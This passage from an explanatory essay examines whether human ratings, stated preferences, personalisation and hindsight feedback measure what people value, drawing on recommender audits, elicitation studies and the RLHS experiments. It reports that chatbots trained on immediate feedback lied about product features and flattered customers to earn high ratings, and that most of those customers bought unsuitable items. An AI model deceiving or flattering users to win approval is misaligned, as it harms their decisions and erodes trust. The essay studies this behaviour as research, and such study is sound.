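The study had eight participants, so it is more a demonstration of a method than a finding. Of the five ratings, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and asking participants whether they would now rate the answer differently may have encouraged them to find fault. Most of the conversations were about homework, so they are weak evidence about personal advice.

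An easier method is to ask raters to think about the long term while they are still reading. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) tested a version of this on personal questions that have no objective answer, comparing a model's usual replies with those of a version trained to act less like an oracle. People chose the retrained version's replies 46% of the time by default and 53% of the time when they judged with self-discovery in mind, so the winning model changed.

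A similar question made almost no difference in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), where 178 people ranked advice from six sources, first by preference and then by which would help more in the longer term. A standard assistant won 65% of comparisons on preference and 67% on longer-term help. Three versions retrained by imitation won 32 to 37% on preference and 34 to 38% on longer-term help.

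The first preferences people gave in that study may already have been sound. Or people may have had only their first impression to go on when forecasting the long term, in which case they would give the same answer twice whether it was right or wrong. Neither study followed anyone who took the advice, so neither shows which question gives better labels.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. One explanation they raise is that some people may want an AI to decide for them. People who gladly hand over a decision may remain content with the result, but the researchers also found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

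### When behaviour is the worse guide

The dating studies might tempt a developer to watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. Social media companies already do this on an enormous scale, using algorithms that learn to show people posts they are likely to reply to, share or linger over.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested the results on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user first, plus the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read all their tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

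| | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But by people's own account, the tweets it chose were only slightly better than the latest tweets, and its political tweets were worse, presumably because it chose tweets for engagement and people reply to political tweets that infuriate them. A label such as engagement can therefore improve results in one area and worsen them in another, and an average across all areas can hide this.

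Milli and colleagues also ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted more like them. The top ten made readers happier and less angry than the algorithm's ten did, but partly because the new ranking left out tweets from the other political side. The top ten were also just as hostile to that side as the algorithm's ten. Serving individuals better in this way might not be good for political debate.

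The audit is good evidence that what people say can be a better guide to what they value than what they do. It isn't independent proof, because Milli and colleagues measured value mainly by asking people. The readers' feelings are a partial check, but they were also reported in the survey, and the researchers didn't check later which tweets people were glad to have read.

The audit calls these answers stated preferences, but people gave them just after reading the tweets, so the answers are more like Maya's opinion of a man she has just met than the list on her profile. The audit therefore doesn't contradict the speed-dating studies. Those studies found that descriptions written in advance predict reactions poorly, while the audit compares two kinds of reaction, and its results favour the more considered one.

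In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used something closer to Maya's list. They surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and examined their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People engage more with what they disagree with, and the algorithm counts that engagement as interest.

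People don't seem to need toxic posts to enjoy a platform. In a two-month experiment, researchers changed how users' feeds ranked posts (Northwestern University, 2026). One version gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. Its users saw less toxic content, and weekly surveys suggested that they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### How far the comparison with dating holds

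People judging an answer, like people judging a date, combine many qualities into one verdict, and one quality can affect how they see the others. The students who watched a warm teacher also liked his accent, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Raters asked to score accuracy and tone separately may therefore still let one affect the other.

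Both also have to predict an experience they haven't had, at least when the answer is advice. But many answers need no prediction. Maya can run a piece of code, check a sum or see whether a joke makes her laugh, and then she mostly knows how good the answer is, whereas a marriage takes much longer to judge. Even with advice, people notice some faults at once. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

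This advantage exists only if people check. The participant who passed on the wrong workplace policy could have looked it up first. A contractor who has to judge dozens of answers an hour has even less reason to check, so a confident tone may influence their judgments more than it should.

Another difference is that Tom has to want Maya too, and part of her attraction to him may depend on how the two of them get on. With a chatbot, she can have any answer she likes and ask for another if it doesn't suit her. The chatbot can therefore easily try out different styles with her, whereas a matchmaker has to arrange a date each time.

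However, the men on Maya's app don't change much in response to her swipes, though they may choose better photographs. Developers do change a language model to make it produce answers that people prefer. A slight weakness for flattery might lead Maya to one disappointing evening, but the same weakness in the people who label training data can change the answers that millions of people receive.

Developers can at least measure the damage by experiment, whereas relationship researchers can't assign people partners at random. A company can randomly give some users a more flattering chatbot and others a less flattering one, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and ask all of them months later how their lives are going.

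## Describing preferences to an AI or showing it past choices

A company can't run a months-long experiment to find out what suits each of its users. If it wants an AI system to act for Maya in particular, it has two cheap options. She can state her preferences in written instructions, or the system can infer them from her past choices. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?*

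### Thirteen bets and a paragraph

Ellis and Huang had 267 adults in the United States choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed $30 or an 80% chance of $40. Participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could look back at their choices as they wrote. They had a reason to write carefully, because the agents' decisions could determine their bonus. Finally, they chose between 13 new but similar pairs. Two AI agents, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted these new choices, one from the participant's first 13 choices and the other from the prompt.

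| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. Choices took little effort to collect, since two from the harder pairs were enough to match the prompt. Two from the easier pairs did worse, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. The agent didn't need to be a language model, since a standard economic formula fitted to each person's attitude to risk predicted 75%.

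The prompts Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so a paragraph of text can hold the necessary information. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That is probably part of why people's own prompts did worse, but people also wrote much less, averaging 239 characters compared with Claude's 1,546. Prompts written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

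The agent with the choices had its largest advantage for people who broke a rule of standard economic theory. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory says the preference should stay the same. The questions could reveal four inconsistencies of this kind. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none of them, while the agent with the choices led by about 7 points for people who showed all four. These people's preferences may be harder to describe.

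The agent given past choices predicted better for 46% of participants and the agent given the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. The agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new questions, and the one given choices was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so it was right in about 57% of disagreements. Even if that rate were the same for everyone, chance over 13 questions would produce a split of about 48% to 30%, with 22% tied. The observed split therefore doesn't show that 28% of people are better at describing their preferences than at revealing them through choices.

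Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than chance. Always picking the agent that was shown past choices would have been right 62% of the time.

A system with access to both sources has to choose which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of conflicts, although by the calculation above the prompt was right in only about 43% of them. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt in 49%.

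Claude's behaviour is easier to defend if the person wants to change. Suppose Maya keeps buying long-shot bets and regretting it, so she tells an agent to avoid them. An agent that copies her past choices will keep buying them. This would count as a success in Ellis and Huang's test, where the target was people's next choices. The study didn't measure whether anyone was satisfied with the results. It also gave past choices an advantage, because the second set of questions was much like the first, with everything relevant on the screen, as in a conjoint experiment. Maya's past swipes are less like the decision of whom to live with.

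### Letting the AI ask the questions

A person who writes instructions has to guess what the AI needs to know. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the model ask instead. They tried three ways of doing so with GPT-4:

- open-ended questions, such as what hobbies someone enjoys and why
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like reading about health
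- test cases, such as whether they would read a particular article that the model had made up

Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one task, using one method. Some answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph or labelled existing examples. The tasks were to specify which articles they would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases.

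The model's questions beat people's own paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also counted how quickly the model learned. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, though the study had too few participants to be sure of this for the moral task. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing.

On the email task, giving the model the paragraphs worked slightly worse than telling it nothing. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A test case in a conversation about stated preferences can expose a mistake like this because the person has to react to something specific, and that reaction is a small revealed preference.

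But a long conversation doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Participants also responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses from the interviews.

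| What GPT-5 or the researchers used | Score on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The hour of conversation produced no detectable improvement, and the margin of error allows for one of at most about three points. For 26 participants, the researchers could also compare the tailored follow-ups with four fixed questions that everyone answered. The tailored follow-ups scored 40.2% and the fixed questions 39.4%, too close to tell apart. Su and colleagues cite a larger test in which adaptive AI interviews likewise predicted people's marketing ratings no better than fixed questionnaires did.

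The interviews helped the model guess people's personality type, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. But when the researchers had another AI model examine the wrong predictions, it found that for 85% of them, nothing in the transcript pointed to the person's answer over the others. For example, Maya might say in an interview that she values both honesty and loyalty, but that doesn't reveal whether she would tell a friend about a partner's affair.

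Five minutes of questions helped in one study and an hour didn't in the other, probably because Li and colleagues' model asked about the judgements it would have to predict, whereas the later interviewer asked about the person in general. Neither study checked whether people were happy with anything a system did for them.

### How a system picks the next question

A good question is one whose answer the system can't already guess. *BED-LLM* (2025) treats the choice of question as a problem in experimental design. The system starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, asks something, and updates the probabilities after each answer. To compare possible questions, it can calculate how much it expects to learn from each:

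expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the system knew her preferences

For a yes-or-no question with probability p of a yes, the uncertainty in bits is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a matchmaking system could ask Maya either whether she wants a kind partner or whether she wants a religious one. About 95% of people say yes to kindness, and half say yes to religion. If people always know what they want, the second term is zero, so the kindness question gives 0.29 bits and the religion question gives 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no question can give.

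People don't always know what they want. If their answers about religion match their actual reactions only 80% of the time, the second term rises to 0.72 bits and the question yields only 0.28 bits, slightly less than the question about kindness, which people answer reliably. A system that assumes its users know what they want will therefore ask too many questions that they can't answer well.

If Maya says she wants a religious partner, the system raises its estimate of the probability that she really does from 50% to 80%. It then recalculates how useful each remaining question would be. A language model can't list every possible set of preferences, but it can generate a varied group of possible users and predict how each would answer.

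*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train a model to ask general questions before specific ones. The researchers remove facts from a user's profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, and have a language model write a question that would recover each fact. They then reverse the order of the questions to make a training example that starts by asking about someone's favourite genre and ends by asking whether they like a particular artist.

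An AI can learn a lot about someone without serving them better. If every man available is secular, Maya's answer about religion won't change whom the system suggests. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, screened its questions for this problem. Two of its researchers rated 54 candidate questions by whether the answer could affect the AI's recommendation, and they kept 18.

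Questions also take up the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models someone who cares about both how many questions they must answer and how closely the result fits their preferences. Suppose a task has ten features and the system guesses each correctly 70% of the time. Asking about a feature ensures the system gets it right, which raises the expected number of correct features by 0.3. If the system already guesses correctly 95% of the time, the gain is only 0.05, and most people would rather it didn't ask.

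### Using a model in place of a respondent

A developer could ask a language model what people would say instead of asking them. An experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, in which people and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of life stories, shows how well this can work. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Each story was several paragraphs long and covered work, family, friendships and death. They analysed 29,748 choices from 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population.

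GPT-5.4 couldn't have memorised the results, because the researchers hadn't published them. The table converts the study's correlations into the percentage of choices each method would predict correctly. The figures for perfect knowledge are estimates from the researchers' model of how randomly people answer.

| Used to predict a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another participant's choice | 61% |
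| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice about four weeks later | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of that person's own preference | 85% |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as anyone could by knowing only what most people prefer. It beat another participant partly because people are inconsistent. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 6 to 9% for the model.

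The gap between 71% and 85% is what a system could gain by learning about the individual. The researchers tried to close it by giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, hardship, money and living a long life. These answers are stated preferences on exactly the subjects that the stories varied. The information changed many of the model's choices, but its success rate rose only from 66% to 68% when it answered immediately and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first.

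GPT-5.4 can therefore stand in for the average American in a study like this much better than it can for Maya. Even for averages, its answers depend on how researchers question it. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life, relative to income, 44% more than people did, though that difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the difference was 126%. Answering immediately also made it about five times as sensitive as people to which story came first, and the order shifted its choices in the opposite direction. Researchers should at least show it each pair of stories in both orders.

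These were imaginary lives, so the study can't show whether people or the model picked the ones that people would have enjoyed living.

### A model of one user against a model of everyone

How well a partner matched the average person's ideals also predicted romantic feelings. When researchers allowed for this, the effect of matching someone's own distinctive ideals fell from 0.19 to 0.11. Developers of personalised AI face the same question of whether a reward model fitted to one user's labels predicts that user's choices better than one fitted to everyone's.

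Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated the two parts directly. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, its features, and gives it a score:

reward for Maya = sum over features of [feature × (shared weight + Maya's deviation)]

If the shared weight on detail is +2 and Maya's deviation is −3, her total weight is −1, so the model predicts that she dislikes the detailed answers most people like. The researchers fitted all the weights together, then set everyone's deviations to zero to measure how much accuracy the model lost.

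For 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the fitted model predicted about 67% of new choices, up from 64% for a standard reward model. The shared weights produced the entire gain, and removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal weights also didn't help on PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For people the model had never seen, using five comparisons to learn how their weights differed from the shared ones made predictions about one point worse.

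The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong enough. In artificial data where users had opposite preferences, models fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared model. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real datasets may still contain weaker tastes, or tastes that depend on the subject of the conversation.

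*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a more favourable result. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its method scored 10 to 15% higher than a single shared model on a standard measure of accuracy. A separate model for each user did poorly because it couldn't learn from other users. But the personalised and shared models were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from personal tastes. The personalised model may also have learned the shared tastes better. Earlier successes also call for caution, because Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the high accuracy published for a similar method. Its developers told them that a software bug had affected the figures.

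Asking the people concerned is better still. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they gave their ratings. Each person talked to four versions of a small language model without knowing which was which.

| Version of the model | Chosen after the first reply | Later rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with adjustments for this person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
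| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with a description of this person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on data from everyone. Adjusting the model to each person added 1.5 points out of 100. When people ranked the four models after a longer conversation, the top two did not differ significantly.

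The version using written descriptions may have done poorly partly because its replies were shorter and people preferred longer ones. After adjustment for length, it was no longer significantly less likely to be someone's favourite.

The trained models' higher ratings also don't prove that they served people better, because these models were more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and people rated replies with those qualities higher. A system that learns Maya's tastes from her immediate ratings may mainly learn which kind of flattery she rates highly.

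Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and description of their values. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, but they picked each person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulated users are therefore a poor test of personalisation, which is a problem for research on clarifying questions that relies on them.

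Benchmark scores are higher but need careful interpretation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could identify which of two answers met a user's particular needs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with up to 76%, while models built for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. Gemini was given no information about the users beyond their questions. It could do well partly because human raters also found the answers that met a user's needs somewhat more helpful in general. Gemini had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage. Adding users' raw histories made reward models less accurate, but first converting a history into a list of what the user probably wanted for the current question usually reversed the loss.

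Results also depend on how the test questions are selected. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) describes a widely used benchmark that keeps only comparisons on which five AI judges strongly disagree. This is a sensible way to look for personal taste, but an improvement measured on these comparisons will be smaller in ordinary use, where people agree more often.

Products increasingly personalise by remembering facts about the user, and this often doesn't help either. In 38.7% of comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the reply that used their personal memories, and in 41.9% they preferred the reply without them. When the researchers pushed the model to personalise more, people preferred the reply without memories in 49.3% of comparisons. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged 54.6% of personalised replies no better than generic ones, while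 AI judges rated the personalised replies more highly than people did.

Personal information is useful when it determines the right answer. For example, a recipe for someone with a nut allergy shouldn't contain nuts, even if most users like them. The weak results come from attempts to infer someone's general tastes and apply them to new questions. Differences in taste seem to be either small compared with what people share or hard to learn from the few dozen ratings most people will provide.

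### Matchmakers that interview their clients

Some dating companies now hope to learn from users' conversations with an AI what they can't learn from profiles and swipes. George Washington University's *AI is Becoming the New Matchmaker* (2026) lists Tinder, Bumble, Facebook Dating, Grindr and the start-ups Known and Overtone among the services introducing AI matchmaking, coaching or assistants.

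The dating service Known interviews people by voice. According to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), one user in San Francisco talked to it for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and whether she wanted something serious. Weeks later, it sent her a match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she wasn't keen to pay $15 to meet him. By October, Song's *AI Dating App* (2026) described the interviews as lasting 30 minutes. Overtone comes from Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge, but in August SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) still called its plans vague.

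Evidence that these interviews lead to happier couples is hard to find, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Long questionnaires couldn't predict which speed daters would particularly like each other, and an hour-long AI interview couldn't predict people's answers to dilemmas. An interview may still be a good way to learn that someone wants children or won't date a smoker. Clients might also tell a patient interviewer things they would never put in a profile.

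A matchmaking company could test whether its interviews reveal what suits each client. With its clients' consent, it could match half of them using their own interviews and half using the interview of another client of the same sex and similar age. If the first group were no happier with their partners a year later than the second, the interviews would have revealed nothing useful about what suits each person. A high rate of second dates wouldn't show that the interviews work, because the company could achieve that by introducing everyone to its most popular clients.

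## Asking for feedback after people have seen the results

Hindsight feedback is a judgement that people give once they know the results of a choice. Waiting a year to ask people whether they are happy is slow, but by then they don't have to guess. Someone who has just read an answer or come home from a first date can only guess how things will turn out. Hindsight feedback matters especially for AI, because developers train a chatbot on people's guesses, and the chatbot can influence those guesses.

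### Taking the forecast away from the person

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in two formulas. Both use EU(s, z; θ), which is how well things will go for a person on average. This depends on the state of the world (s), the person's preferences (θ), and their state of mind after talking to the AI (z), which affects what they do next.

foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

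hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

E means the average. In the foresight value, b(s | z) is how likely the person thinks each state of the world is after the conversation. In the hindsight value, P(s | w) is how likely each state is according to a world model, an AI model that uses the information w to predict what will happen. The chatbot can change the person's beliefs by telling them something false, but it can't change the world model's prediction if developers keep the conversation out of w.

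Suppose Maya needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about one that doesn't have it. A suitable television is worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says the television is 8K, she is 90% sure it's telling the truth and buys the television.

| What the chatbot says | What Maya does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
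| It is 8K | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
| It isn't 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value rewards the lie, and training on the hindsight value rewards the truth.

The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly predicts 20% of the time that the television is 8K, the lie still scores −0.6. Describing the picture more enthusiastically doesn't raise the score because, as Liang and colleagues point out, the chatbot can't distort the prediction. But if the world model were wrong more than half the time, the lie would score above zero, and training would reward the chatbot for persuading Maya to buy.

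Once people have seen the results, false hopes no longer affect their feedback, but flattery still can, because they remember the conversation.

### A shop with simulated customers

It would be slow, and sometimes unethical, to let people act on bad advice just to collect better labels. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

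1. The chatbot advises a customer, played by a language model.
2. The customer picks one of three options or buys nothing.
3. A world model works out the result, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer, now knowing the result, says which of two such conversations was more satisfactory.

Developers then train the chatbot on these comparisons as they would in RLHF. For the ordinary RLHF version, the researchers left out the third step.

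The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer had to ask about. Sometimes a feature was unspecified, which gave the chatbot a chance to admit that it didn't know. The chatbots were small versions of Meta's Llama, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and also served as the world model. For each task, they collected 11,000 pairs of conversations, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the results on another 1,200 examples.

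They scored each decision as follows:

- −1 if the customer bought something that failed the requirement
- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, if the purchase was suitable

A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

As ordinary RLHF training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The table shows the final results for the smaller chatbot in the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. "Reward model" means training against a separate reward model, and "direct" means direct preference optimisation.

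| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate feedback, direct | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight feedback, reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight feedback, direct | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight feedback, reward model, with the chatbot's own model predicting results | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. They were nearly as satisfied as the scale allowed. With hindsight feedback, customers did only slightly better than if they had bought nothing, but much better than when they were misled. The last row suggests that a fairly weak world model is enough in this setting.

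The larger chatbot showed the same pattern on restaurants and courses. Training it only on shopping also affected how truthful it was on other tasks. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

### People in place of simulated customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the larger chatbot. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the item or return it.

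| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found little difference between them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with how well people had done. The other chatbot's ratings did correlate with how well people had done, presumably because customers who have heard the truth have better reasons for being pleased or displeased.

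The participants were rating imaginary purchases that took about five minutes, and the researchers had told them what to want. Someone assigned 8K as an "absolute requirement" could hardly avoid being disappointed on learning that the television lacked it. The study shows that people penalise a false claim once they discover it, but not whether anyone would have enjoyed the television.

The result also depended on facts the shop already had. A developer could have caught the same false claims by checking them against the product table. Simulation would be more valuable where no such table exists, such as when Maya asks whether she should apologise to Tom, but then the world model would have to predict how Tom will react.

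All the feedback used in training came from a language model. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about 6% of such tests. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out disagreement between people, so the check gives little evidence of how well the model could stand in for Maya.

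People who give feedback after seeing a result can still miss that a better option existed. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two met the requirement, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and would have learned afterwards that it was suitable, but not that they had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues could fix this in a simulation by showing customers the facts about every option. Real customers rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and Maya can't find out what a year with another man would have been like.

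Later research has done more to support the claim that RLHF has this problem than to test whether RLHS solves it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping data, among other tests, and also found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained with a more realistic simulated user later met more of the items on a checklist for real users' requests, though some of the differences between methods were small. Better simulated users might improve RLHS too, but the checklist didn't measure how things turned out.

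*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a recommendation system on simulated reactions to items that users had never seen. Over ten rounds of recommendations, the system earned a higher total reward from the simulator than competing systems. This is a weak test, because the system had trained on the simulator's rewards and may have learned the simulator's mistakes. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy and not an oracle. The simulator also predicts engagement, which can differ from what people value, as it did with Twitter's algorithm.

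### Dates between AI personas

If a simulation can stand in for owning a television, it might also stand in for meeting someone. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) tried this with records of 8,378 real four-minute speed dates between 552 people, held from 2002 to 2004. A language model turned each person's age, interests, self-ratings and stated preferences into a description of 300 to 500 words. A second model then played both people on a date, writing their private thoughts and what they said aloud. Another model read the spoken conversation and rated the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10.

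The researchers compared these ratings with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each questionnaire answer a weight. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen couple who matched above one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.50. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found.

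| Method, using only information from before the date | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| AI observer of the simulated date | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Ratings from the observer and both AI daters | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the two profiles | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The simulated dates did no better than the regression, which needs no conversation. The F1 of 0.67 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that predicted a match every time would also score 0.67 if half the couples in the test had matched.

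When the researchers added information recorded during the real dates, the observer's F1 stayed at 0.67 and the regression's fell to 0.61. More information shouldn't make a good method worse, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. These figures also don't separate special attraction from general popularity, and popularity is the one that questionnaires can partly predict.

Shang and colleagues also simulated arguments and crises for 170 married or divorced couples, based on 54 questions about each relationship. The observer reached an AUC of 0.92, but logistic regression reached 1.00, meaning it separated the married and divorced couples perfectly. No forecast of divorce is that good, so the divorced people were probably describing marriages that had already failed, and their answers reflected the outcome.

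They prove that their predictions approach the best possible matching as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. But it is hard to make simulated people behave like real ones. The simulated shop worked because the answer was already in the product table. A simulated Tom is based only on what Tom wrote on a form and what a language model has learned about people in general. If the real Tom is funny only with Maya, a longer simulated conversation can't reveal it.

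### What people get wrong afterwards

Real experience contains what a simulation leaves out, so a developer might prefer to wait and ask. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal the more of the outcome people have seen. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the share of the possible difference between two options that remains unseen after N steps is at most

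γ^(N + 1)

With weekly steps and γ at 0.95, that is 49% after three months and 7% after a year. The proof assumes that people then make only random mistakes when they judge everything they have seen, but psychologists have found several systematic errors.

Feedback given afterwards depends on memory. In the cold-water experiment, people seemed to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end. Suppose Maya uses two AI assistants for four weeks each. Her weeks with the first rate 5, 5, 5 and 2 out of 7, and her weeks with the second rate 2, 3, 3 and 5. The first is better on average, at 4.25 compared with 3.25. But if she judges each assistant by the average of its worst week and its last, the first scores 2 and the second 3.5, so she recommends the wrong one. The rule may not hold over whole weeks of use, but a developer who always surveyed people at the end of the month could train a model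 to be especially pleasant in the last few days.

People also tend to like something more after choosing it, so Maya may insist that apologising to Tom was wise partly because she did it. This favours persuasive AIs, because the more people they talk into acting, the more people will defend what they did. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing everyone who received advice, whether or not they followed it, with a control group. Luettgau and colleagues did this and found that personal advice from an AI temporarily lowered people's well-being but had no lasting effect.

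Adaptation is harder to deal with because it changes the standard people judge by. People lower their ideals when a partner falls short of them, so Maya's 5 out of 7 might mean that Tom suits her or that she has stopped hoping for more. Liang and colleagues' formulas treat her preferences, θ, as fixed, so they don't allow for this.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) does allow preferences to change. It proposes that an AI should keep a person's later regret below some limit, judged by the preferences the person has at that time. It acknowledges that the judgment then depends on when the person is asked. A more serious problem is that the AI may have helped change those preferences. An assistant that gradually taught Maya to expect little from her friends could earn her sincere approval at the end of the year. To detect this, researchers could record her standards at the start and later ask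 her to judge the result by both the old and new standards. She may have good reasons for changing her mind, so neither answer is automatically right.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

People can misjudge an outcome in hindsight even when they have no earlier decision to defend and the outcome is as simple as how long a task took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

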